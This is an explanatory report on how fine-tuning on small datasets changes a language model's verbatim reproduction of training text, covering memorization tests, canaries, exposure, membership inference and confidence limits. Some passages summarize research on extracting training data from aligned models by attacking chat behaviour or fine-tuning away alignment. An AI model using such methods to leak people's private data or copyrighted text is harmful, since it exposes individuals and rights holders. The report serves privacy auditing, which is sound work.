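# How fine-tuning on small datasets changes a language model's verbatim reproduction of training text

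## What regurgitation is and how fine-tuning can change it

Regurgitation is a language model's reproduction of a passage from its training text, word for word or nearly so. The passage may be a page of a novel, a software licence or a customer's account number, so regurgitation concerns both the owners of texts and the people the texts describe. Many firms and individuals now fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small collection of their own documents, and this can change what the model regurgitates. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five kinds of privacy incident in language-model systems, one of which is regurgitation. The others, such as a breach of a provider's chat logs, can happen without copying from training data and need different safeguards.

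### How a language model learns text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 50 tokens of English come to about 37 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, a model trained on fairy tales would probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). To generate text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The program may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

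The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of sampling a passage verbatim is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model is given the start of a passage and assigns each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, sampling reproduces all 50 about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about three times in five. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time in both cases, because the correct token is always the most probable one.

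Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a passage, so it is low for text that the model predicts well and high for text that it predicts badly. Training lowers the loss on the training text by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the surest way to minimize that loss would be to memorize which token comes next at every point in the training text. A model can store only a little of an enormous training text this way.

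Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text, up to trillions of tokens, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Alignment training then uses example instructions and human ratings to make the model follow instructions and decline some requests, including requests for long copyrighted passages. Fine-tuning continues training a base or aligned model, called the starting model, on a much smaller dataset, called the fine-tuning set. An epoch is one full pass over this set. Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. The adapter's size is one of the settings that affect copying.

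This report uses one invented example throughout. A firm fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) with 8 billion weights. It trains the model for five epochs on 2,000 customer emails of about 200 tokens each, or about 400,000 tokens in total. One paragraph appears in 40 of the emails, and some emails contain a six-digit account number. The model trains on each email 5 times and on the repeated paragraph 200 times (40 emails × 5 epochs).

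### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, wrote their definitions for lawyers who were using "memorization" in several senses. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. In a language model, this means the weights encode the passage and can give it a very high probability. Extraction means a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation means the model outputs one, whatever the user intended, so every extraction is also a regurgitation. If an employee of the firm asks for a polite reply and the draft contains another customer's account number, the model has regurgitated the number. If an outsider deliberately gets the model to output the number, that is also extraction.

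A model that repeats what the user has just typed is doing neither. When the employee pastes in an email and the reply quotes the account number from it, the number came from the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the weights store it. Short matches are weak evidence because common phrases turn up by coincidence. Researchers therefore usually require at least 50 matching tokens, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. An account number is far shorter than that, so tests for such secrets compare the model's behaviour on the real value with its behaviour on similar values that were never in the data.

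A model can memorize a passage and never output it. Next-token probabilities depend on the preceding tokens, so the passage may become probable only after a beginning that no user types. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared two kinds of prompt on three models whose full training data is public. They gave each model either the first 50 tokens of a training document or an ordinary sentence absent from the training data. By the researchers' score, document openings produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim text as ordinary sentences. But in three of four comparisons, models given no prompt or only one common word copied about as much as they did from document openings, or more. Most of this copied text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

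A single sampled answer may also miss, by chance, a passage that the hundredth would contain. Alignment training may lead the model to refuse, or the firm running the service may filter its output. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books, which holds scans of whole books in its database but permanently withholds from searchers one snippet on each page and one page in every ten. The comparison is imperfect, as they say, because a model does not store text as a database does, and nobody can look up a passage in the weights.

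Fine-tuning on personal data also shows the gap between storage and output. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning set, then measured statistical signs of memorization and tried to extract the values. Strong signs of memorization did not reliably identify which individual values they could extract.

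Research on regurgitation began with canaries, which are invented random records inserted into training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether a trained model gave canaries higher probability than equally plausible records left out of its training data. They used the test to limit data exposure in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing emails. Later work on GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on public web pages, extracted training text without canaries. More than 600 of 1,800 candidate outputs were verbatim training text, although GPT-2's average loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than on unseen text. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies canaries to fine-tuning.

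### Two separate questions about a fine-tuned model

One question is whether the model now repeats its fine-tuning set, which for the firm means outputting passages from the 2,000 emails. Private emails are unlikely to have been in the pretraining text, so a long exact copy of a distinctive one almost certainly comes from the fine-tuning. But boilerplate such as a standard confidentiality notice may appear on thousands of web pages, so the starting model may already have been able to complete it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) therefore discard every sequence that the model reproduced before fine-tuning, then count what it has memorized.

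Fine-tuning can make a model repeat pretraining text that the starting model did not output. If the firm's model begins to produce pages of a novel after fine-tuning on emails, the novel was already in the weights, and fine-tuning only made it easier to extract. Cooper makes the same distinction in describing experiments that fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted newspaper articles that came from earlier training.

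The two questions need different evidence. The firm has all 2,000 emails and can search the model's output for each of them, but it will rarely have a copy of the pretraining text. Deleting repeated paragraphs from the emails can make the model less likely to recite them, but it doesn't remove a novel memorized in pretraining from the weights. Finding no problem with one kind of text therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the other.

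### Why a small dataset can end up in the output

Developers often pretrain a large model for about one epoch, while a small fine-tuning set usually gets several, and each further epoch lowers the loss on the same passages. The firm's model has 8 billion weights and its dataset has only 400,000 tokens, so little prevents the model from storing a good part of the text outright. Even a model too small to hold its dataset can store a particular secret. *The Secret Sharer* describes a network of about 600,000 weights trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing an invented social security number. Given the first few digits, the network completed the rest. Training stopped when loss on unseen text was lowest, so too many epochs cannot explain the result.

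The fine-tuning set also comes last, so no later updates overwrite what the model learns from the emails. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which models tended to forget examples from early in training unless those examples appeared again, probably because later updates overwrote them. Those studies mostly concern the order of text within pretraining, and the survey lists the effect of order among its open questions, so this reason is more tentative than the number of passes.

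The kind of text also affects how much a model regurgitates. Personal data is full of repeated phrases, such as greetings, signatures, disclaimers and answers pasted from a template. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a research model with 1.4 billion weights, for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens from each of several sources. The model reproduced 4.6% of the sequences after training on emails from the energy company Enron, compared with 0.015% for general web text, a rate about 300 times lower. The researchers attribute the high rate for emails largely to duplicated and templated text. Dataset size can't explain the difference, since the number of sequences and epochs was the same for both sources. A small set of emails is prone to regurgitation because of both its content and its size.

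Rare facts are hard to predict because they don't follow from general patterns. A model that has learned the firm's style can predict "my account number is" from ordinary English, but not the six digits that follow. With no pattern to use, the correct number has a probability of one in a million, a loss of about 13.8 in natural logarithms. The model can lower that loss on the training emails only by storing the digits. The number of repetitions needed varies widely between models. In the experiments of Noor and colleagues, which ran for three epochs, two of the four models reproduced at least half of the planted values once each value appeared 10 times in the data. A third model did so at 50 appearances, and the fourth did not even at 50. In the firm's run, the model trains on an account number from a single email 5 times, compared with 200 times for the recurring paragraph. The paragraph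 is more likely to appear in the output, but the account number would do more harm.

### Why the starting model matters for pretraining text

A base model has not been trained to withhold anything, so it will reproduce any pretraining text it has memorized when given a suitable beginning. A comparison before and after fine-tuning counts this copying as already present. More training may even reduce it. Barmina and colleagues tested a base model named Comma before and after another developer continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, most of them Danish. Long verbatim copying of the original training text fell only modestly. One third of the additional text came from the original collection, which may have helped the model retain some memorized passages, but 30 billion tokens is also 15,000 times the 2 million in the firm's five epochs. This evidence suggests that a fine-tuned base model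 will repeat about as much pretraining text as before.

Alignment training suppresses a model's copying without removing the memorized text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that the aligned ChatGPT of the time seemed 50 times more private than any earlier model they tested, until an attack on its chat behaviour made it emit training text 150 times as often as in normal use. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples with two methods that undo alignment, one of which was fine-tuning.

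Meta publishes both a base and an aligned version of Llama-3.1-405B, so the two can be compared directly. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) scored how much of several copyrighted books each version reproduced. The base model reached 92%, the aligned model 10.5% to 24.5%, and the aligned model fine-tuned on one novelist's books 49.7% to 80.3%. Cooper rejects the score, which counts matches of only five words, so the percentages are in dispute. But Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized earlier, and calls this well established.

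These experiments used fine-tuning data chosen to undo alignment or to teach a model to write literary prose, and 2,000 customer emails aren't meant to do either. The firm would have to test its own model to find out whether the emails weaken alignment enough to matter. If it started with an aligned model, fine-tuning could cause new copying of pretraining text, but if it started with the base model, most of the copying it finds will have been there before fine-tuning.

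## Measure copying before and after fine-tuning

If a fine-tuned model outputs a passage from its training text, the starting model may have been able to output it too. To find out what fine-tuning changed, the firm has to run the same test on both models and compare the results passage by passage. For the test, it needs the 2,000 emails and some similar emails that it kept out of training.

### The procedure

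The firm chooses its test passages before it looks at any output, so that it can't pick ones that happen to look copied. The simplest list takes the first 100 tokens of each email, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. That gives 2,000 tests but ignores the second half of every 200-token email, where the repeated paragraph may be. A 100-token window moved one token at a time gives 101 tests per email and 202,000 in all. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) test whole books with overlapping windows of this kind in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. Account numbers and pretraining text each need their own list. The firm can draw the pretraining list from published works that were probably in the pretraining data.

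The firm then runs the same test on both models, using the same prompts, decoding method and output length. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the test rather than from fine-tuning. If the firm trained the model on pairs of customer messages and replies, each prompt should include the customer's message, because the model learned to predict the reply from it.

Each passage now has two results, one per model, and the firm counts the four combinations. These invented counts are for the first 100 tokens of each email:

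| | Fine-tuned model reproduces the passage | Fine-tuned model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model reproduces the passage | 5 | 7 |
| Starting model does not | 90 | 1,898 |

The starting model reproduces 12 passages and the fine-tuned model 95. The net rise of 83 combines 90 newly reproduced passages with 7 that the fine-tuned model no longer reproduces. The firm should report gains and losses separately, because with pretraining text both could be large and still cancel out.

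A stricter comparison would use two models whose training data differed by a single record. Xiong and colleagues call this approach counterfactual memorization. One version counts a passage as memorized if a model trained on it reproduces it approximately and a model trained without it does not. Training a new model for every record takes too much compute, so researchers leave out whole groups of records at a time. Using the starting model for comparison takes less compute, but that model has seen none of the 2,000 emails. Fine-tuning also teaches the firm's style and stock phrases, so the fine-tuned model may complete an email it never saw.

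The firm can measure that effect with reference records, which here are emails from the same inbox that it left out of training and that share no long passage with the training emails. Suppose the fine-tuned model completes 9 of 300 reference emails, or 3%. At that rate, it would complete about 60 of the 2,000 training emails from style alone, so most of the 90 new matches would be weak evidence of copying.

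### The 50-token prefix test

In the prefix test, the model receives the prefix and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. A passage counts as reproduced only if all 50 tokens match the target, and the rate is the share of tested passages that are reproduced. Developers routinely publish this rate for new models (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*). One study used prefixes of up to 500 tokens and another used a prefix and target of only 32 tokens each, so rates from different reports may not be comparable. Longer prefixes tend to produce more copying, so the firm could repeat the test on its 200-token emails with a 150-token prefix before relying on a low rate from a 50-token prefix.

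Greedy decoding produces only one output, so it can miss a passage that the model would often produce by sampling. Hayes and colleagues show this with Pythia 12B and a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of the target, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. If the model had been given that token, greedy decoding would have produced the rest of the target. Top-40 sampling, which draws each token from the 40 most probable, reproduces the whole target with probability 16.2%, or about once every six attempts on average.

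### The probability of a passage

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability p that the model samples the target after the prefix, which is the product of the target's 50 token probabilities. A program can calculate p exactly by running the model once over the passage, without generating any text. The chance that the target appears at least once in n independent samples is then

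1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the target's tokens have an average probability of 0.95 (the geometric mean, because the probabilities are multiplied). Then p = 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. One sample usually won't contain the passage, but nine samples give a slightly better than even chance that at least one will, and 38 give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 training passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

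They then applied both measures to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the targets with greedy decoding and could reproduce 9.04% with unlimited top-40 samples. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even unlimited sampling misses some targets because top-40 sampling gives zero probability to any token outside the top 40, so it can never generate a target containing one.

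The greedy rate can also overstate what users see. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of targets with at least a 50% chance of appearing reached the greedy rate only after more than 17 samples. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar-sized model trained on the same collection, but GPT-Neo was more likely to reproduce the emails at every number of samples that Hayes and colleagues compared. A firm that chose between two training runs by the greedy rate alone could pick the model more likely to copy.

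The firm still has to decide what value of p is too small to matter. If all 100,000 prompts in a year ended with the opening of the same email, a p of 0.00003 would give a 95% chance of at least one copy. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculate that a passage with p = 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same chance, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. They propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if its probability is clearly above that of comparable unseen text and someone could realistically generate it within a stated number of attempts.

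### Near-verbatim copies

A 50-token copy with one changed comma scores zero on an exact test. Near-verbatim tests allow a stated number of differences, which researchers usually count with Hamming or Levenshtein distance. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two equally long sequences differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A dropped word near the start shifts every later word, so it can produce a large Hamming distance while adding only one or two edits to the Levenshtein distance.

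With greedy decoding, a near-verbatim test is easy, since there is only one output to compare with the target. The probabilistic version has to add up the probabilities of every output close enough to count:

p(near-verbatim) = sum of Pr(v | prefix) over all outputs v within the allowed distance of the target

For a 50-token target and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing two substitutions gives more than a trillion possible outputs. Sampling avoids listing them but takes many attempts. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one output of a kind that appears 1% of the time. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

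In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation to about that of generating 20 samples. At each step, their program extends each of 20 partial outputs with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the fiftieth token, it instead keeps every candidate within five edits of the target and adds up their exact probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true probability of producing such a match, because it includes only some of the matching outputs. The method works because memorized text stays near the top of the model's predictions. For a 50-token target to reach a probability of 0.001, its tokens must have an average probability of about 0.87.

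The researchers count a passage as extractable at 0.001 or above, a cut-off validated in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). On 10,000 passages of Wikipedia from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open research model, the measures gave quite different rates:

| Measure | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact | 0.61% |
| Greedy, up to five edits | 1.62% |
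| Probabilistic, exact | 1.42% |
| Probabilistic, up to five edits | 2.57% |

The same tests gave rates near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training. Exact matching missed passages that the model would often produce nearly verbatim. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the cut-off for copying only when the researchers allowed edits. Their average near-verbatim probability was 0.086, and a typical difference was a space beside a dash. These rates are lower bounds because beam search can drop a matching output early.

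Allowing five edits in 50 tokens works better for prose than for templated emails. In a standard reply, the customer's name and account number may be the only tokens that differ between emails. A near-verbatim test would count the model's output as a copy of one customer's email even if the model had filled in another name. The firm should therefore check the personal details separately and require an exact match on them.

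### Canaries and exposure

For secrets as short as an account number, Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure called exposure in *The Secret Sharer*. After training, the tester ranks a canary among all the values it could have had, from most to least probable, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a million possible six-digit numbers. If the canary ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. A canary that the model has not memorized is equally likely to land at any rank, so half of these canaries have at least 1 bit of exposure and about one in a thousand reaches 10 bits by luck. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that with no memorization the median exposure is 1 bit but the mean is about 1.44, and prefers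 the median because a few lucky ranks raise the mean.

Scoring a million candidates for every canary is slow, so testers often rank the canary against a sample of reference values, which lowers the highest possible exposure. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for computer-security teams, used a set about the size of the firm's. The researchers added 20 canaries, such as invented network addresses, to 3,000 real records and repeated each canary 10 times. They ranked each one against 100 valid variants from the same address range or with the same ending, so that the model could not score well by learning the format alone. A canary that ranked first would get the highest possible exposure, about 6.7 bits. Among a million candidates, the same exposure would mean a rank near 10,000.

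Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a number, not how likely the model is to output it. The top-ranked number may have a probability of one in ten thousand, a hundred times better than chance but still unlikely to appear in a reply. *Unmasking the Secret Code* therefore reports exposure and exact recovery separately. In its experiments, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails as formal ones. The formal version of each canary email ended with a four-digit code, which the rough version either showed or hid.

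When the rough version showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later without the prompt, even after many repetitions. Recall could become reliable when the rough version hid the code. If the firm's training replies contain account numbers that aren't in the customer's message, a canary whose number appears in both the message and the reply will understate the risk.

Other canaries in the same run also affect the result. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, canaries that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure if the run also included canaries repeated up to 64 times. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to chance. A tester who mixes rarely and often repeated canaries to find the fewest repetitions that raise exposure may therefore get a misleading answer for the rare ones.

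Exposure can also serve as a check on differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much one record can change the model. The limit is called ε, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Jagielski derives a lower bound on it from the median exposure:

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 5 bits implies that ε is at least about 2.8, before correcting for sampling error. If each canary appears 10 times in the data, the tester divides this bound by 10, because the privacy guarantee applies to one record.

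### Loss gaps and membership inference

The easiest sign of memorization to measure is the loss gap, the average loss on reference emails minus the average loss on training emails. A wide gap shows that the training emails influenced the model, but not that the model will reproduce them. If the loss per token is 2.0 on reference emails and 1.2 on training emails, a 50-token passage from a training email has a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰, or 10⁻²⁶. That is roughly 10¹⁷ times the probability of a comparable passage from a reference email, but still too low for the passage to ever appear in the model's output.

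Membership inference turns the same signal into a guess about a single record. The tester scores a record and guesses that it was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. Using raw loss as the score has a flaw, since ordinary text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Xiong and colleagues describe several corrections, including subtracting the loss of a second model and comparing the text with slightly altered versions of itself. For a fine-tuned model the starting model is a natural second model:

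score = log Pr(record | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(record | starting model)

Testers often report the share of training records they identify while wrongly flagging a fixed share of unseen ones, such as 1%. Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Both figures depend on well-matched reference records. If the firm trains on last year's emails and uses this year's as references, a difference in loss may only reflect new products or new staff. Even a correct guess about membership reveals only that an email was in the training set. That is much less useful to an outsider than the account number itself, although for some records membership alone is sensitive.

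### How the choice of canary changes the result

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) compared kinds of canary on a fine-tuning task close to the firm's. They fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B for one epoch on about 466,000 Enron emails, using LoRA with a rank of 64 (the rank sets the size of the adapter). For each kind of canary, they made 6,000 examples, mixed 3,000 into the training data and held back 3,000 as references. In the main experiments, each inserted canary appeared 10 times, and these copies together replaced 6.4% of the training data.

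The researchers generated their own canaries by prompting the aligned version of the same model to write plausible internal emails for an energy company, which required no access to the real emails. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the model more likely to pick less probable tokens as it increases. At 0.8 the model wrote ordinary business emails, and at 2 and above the text broke down into mixed languages and fragments. They compared these canaries with strings of random tokens, real Enron emails, real openings with generated endings, and a template filled with invented personal details.

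They ran two tests on each kind. The membership test used the score that subtracts the starting model. In the reconstruction test the model received 50 tokens of a canary and had to produce the next 10. Since some endings are guessable, the researchers subtracted a baseline:

lift = inserted canaries completed − held-back canaries completed

The calculation covered exact completions and completions with up to five edits. Generated canaries gave the strongest results for both membership detection and completion, but at different temperatures. Membership was easiest to detect for strange, high-temperature text, while the model most often completed canaries generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5. Random tokens gave a weak membership signal until they appeared 30 times.

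The researchers also tested whether text generated by the fine-tuned model leaks the model's training data. They sampled 100,000 emails from that model, trained a second model on them and scored the original canaries under the second model. With 1% of unseen canaries wrongly flagged, the test identified 32.7% of the inserted canaries written at temperature 2, 12.3% of those that were real Enron emails and 2.4% of those that were random strings. Testing only random strings would have suggested that the generated emails leaked almost nothing. When each canary appeared three times instead of 10, the test identified at most 2.8% of any kind.

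The best temperature also depends on the adapter's rank. In tests on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 0.8–1.0 at rank 4 to 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. All of these results come from one email collection and one family of models. In some runs, the large share of canaries slightly worsened the model's loss on unseen emails.

The firm's set is more than 200 times smaller, so the firm cannot copy the design directly. If canaries made up 6.4% of 2,000 emails, that would be 128 canary emails. Repeating each canary 10 times would leave room for only 12 different ones, and over five epochs the model would train on each of them 50 times, compared with five times for an ordinary email. Using 128 different canaries once each would be much closer to how the model trains on a real email.

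### When a match is not evidence of copying

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how often short matches arise without memorization. They gave OLMo 2 32B 50-token openings from 5,000 Wikipedia entries in its training data and from 5,000 entries dated after its training cutoff. When the target was the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate, estimated from the later entries, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent copying could therefore be predictable text. With 50-token targets, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. That false-positive rate rested on one match, with text that turned out to have been in the training data. The book score that Cooper rejects uses five-word matches, so it may also count predictable text as copying.

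The control for pretraining text is similar text published after the training cutoff, and the control for the emails is the reference records. Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from a separate spam collection as a control. With 500,000 samples per prompt, 4.4% of the Enron training targets had at least a 90% chance of appearing in Pythia 2.8B's output, compared with only 0.3% of the unseen targets.

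Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. For each passage they count how many of N reference passages have a probability at least as high, and calculate

p-value = (1 + references scoring at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

A low p-value means that almost no unseen text of the same kind is as probable as the passage. With 300 reference emails, the lowest possible p-value is 1/301, or 0.33%. If the firm used that threshold for all 2,000 emails, it should expect up to about seven false alarms even if the model had memorized nothing. More reference emails would lower that number. A passage that the test doesn't flag may still be memorized, since another prompt might bring it out.

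Reference texts can contain training text. In another experiment, the researchers matched four books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. One of the later books repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data too, so they removed such passages before setting the baseline. The firm has the same problem if a reference email includes the paragraph that appears in 40 training emails.

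A prompt that contains the answer causes false matches. In an extreme example, researchers asked the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 to repeat text in the prompt. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen. Searching for an odd prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence has a similar weakness. With Llama 2 13B, such a search succeeded for a famous sports quotation, but also for a sentence that a basketball player said long after the model's training ended.

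Personal details often leak into the prompt less obviously. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, re-examined reports that models leak email addresses and phone numbers. They call their approach Cue-Resistant Memorization. A match counts as evidence only if the prompt gives little help, which they measure as

cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target ÷ length of the target

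If a customer's message mentions "the account ending 913" and the full number is 482913, the longest shared run is three of the six digits, so the cue is 0.5. If the message quotes the full number, the cue is 1.

The researchers tested three multilingual models, with 560 million to 13 billion weights, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. All the details came from mC4, the public web collection the models were trained on. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue was 0.90 for the completed addresses and 0.85 for the completed phone numbers, compared with 0.50 and 0.18 for the failures. Among prompts with a cue below 0.5, the success rate for addresses was close to zero. The model reproduced phone numbers only when the prompt already contained most of the digits, for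 example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

They also gave the models only a person's name, or a name with one other detail, and asked for the missing detail. The models recovered at most about 0.06% of email addresses. Roughly 80% of these were Gmail accounts, most of them the person's name in a common format. The few phone numbers recovered were all in Russian, and each one also appeared as part of the email address in the prompt. Prompts that asked for lists of addresses or numbers, without naming anyone, produced few real ones, and many of those were generic addresses such as "info@". Eight membership-inference methods had AUROC scores between 0.50 and 0.60, little better than guessing.

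This is good evidence that earlier tests exaggerated leakage of personal data from pretraining. It is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning, which the researchers did not test. Their models had read the personal details among a vast amount of web text, while the firm's model trains on each email five times in a set of only 400,000 tokens. The experiments by Noor and colleagues, described earlier in this report, recovered planted values from fine-tuned models. When the cue is high, a match also doesn't show whether the model had memorized the detail. To find out more, the firm can remove the number from the prompt, including from any quoted earlier message, and test again.

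Some values are easy to guess even when the prompt contains no part of them. If all the firm's account numbers start with "20", the model can learn to guess those two digits, which narrows the million candidates to 10,000. Numbers that the model has not memorized will then have a median exposure of about 7.6 bits, which looks like memorization. Ranking each number only against unused numbers that start with "20" brings the median back to 1 bit.

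The last kind of false evidence is text that the starting model already reproduced. The firm removes those passages from its count of new copying, as in the table of four outcomes. To find them, it should test the starting model with the strictest measure it applies to the fine-tuned model. If the starting model produces a notice with probability 0.4 but its greedy output differs by one word, and fine-tuning corrects that word, a greedy test would record the notice as new. Comparing the notice's probability before and after fine-tuning avoids this error.

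### What a result of zero can rule out

If the true rate of copying is r, the chance of seeing no copies in N independent tests is (1 − r)ᴺ. With a rate of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero copies in 300 tests therefore allows a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit when no copies are seen is 3 divided by the number of tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard method for such limits, gives the same answer in its one-sided form and about 1.2% in the two-sided form that many papers report. If the model reproduces none of the firm's 128 canaries, the one-sided limit is about 2.3%.

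The limit matters when the tested records stand for a larger group. If the firm tests 300 randomly chosen training emails and finds no copies, as many as 20 of the 2,000 emails could still be reproducible. If it runs the greedy test on all 2,000, there is no sampling error for those emails and prompts, so the limit doesn't apply. Reference records always stand for a larger group, namely all the emails the firm might have received but didn't train on.

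Suppose the fine-tuned model reproduces 15 of the 2,000 training emails and none of the 300 reference emails. If training on an email made no difference, 15 matches scattered at random over all 2,300 emails would miss the reference emails about one time in eight, so the firm can't rule out chance. With 90 matches in the training emails and none in the reference emails, the probability would be about three in a million.

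These calculations assume independent tests, but emails are often not independent. Replies in one thread quote each other, so 300 emails from 30 threads carry less information than 300 from separate customers. Overlapping windows from one email aren't independent either, because they share most of their tokens. To calculate the confidence limit, the firm should test one email per thread and count each email once, however many windows it contains.

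## Estimate how much of a small dataset the model will repeat

Fine-tuned models usually repeat more of their fine-tuning set than the starting model could, but the measured share of tested passages they repeat ranges from none to nearly all. Much of this variation comes from how many times the model trains on a passage and whether training requires the model to output it.

*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested code models on samples from their fine-tuning data. The model had memorized 55% of the samples after one epoch and 61% after three. Some of this memorization predated fine-tuning, since StarCoder2-3B, an open code model, already reproduced 120 of 917 samples, 107 of which were software licences. *FictionalQA* (2025) used invented documents, which no model can have read in pretraining. With enough epochs, the strongest models memorized the ending of every document,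 even though the training data also included ordinary web text.

### How often a value must appear

Noor and colleagues measured how many times a private value has to appear in the fine-tuning data before the model outputs it. They used 800 email addresses and phone numbers from a collection of texts with labelled personal details. In each training example, the model had to supply a value given the text before it. Of these values, 200 appeared once in the data, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. The researchers mixed the resulting 8,450 examples into 75,000 others, which covered news classification, sentence comparison and listing the personal details in a text.

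They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights for three epochs, using the same learning rate and LoRA settings. Each run was repeated with three random seeds, which change chance elements of training such as the order of the data. After training, each model received the text before every value again. A value counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere in the greedy output. These are the average rates without any privacy protection:

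| Times in the data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

VaultGemma, the only model that never reached half, is also the only one pretrained with differential privacy. The researchers don't report recovery rates for the models before fine-tuning, but guessing can't explain much of the result, because three of the four fine-tuned models recovered none of the 200 values that appeared once.

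Each column of the table covers different values, so the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 values at several levels of repetition. The model recovered none of them when each appeared once, 36% at five appearances, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty, so repetition itself caused the increase.

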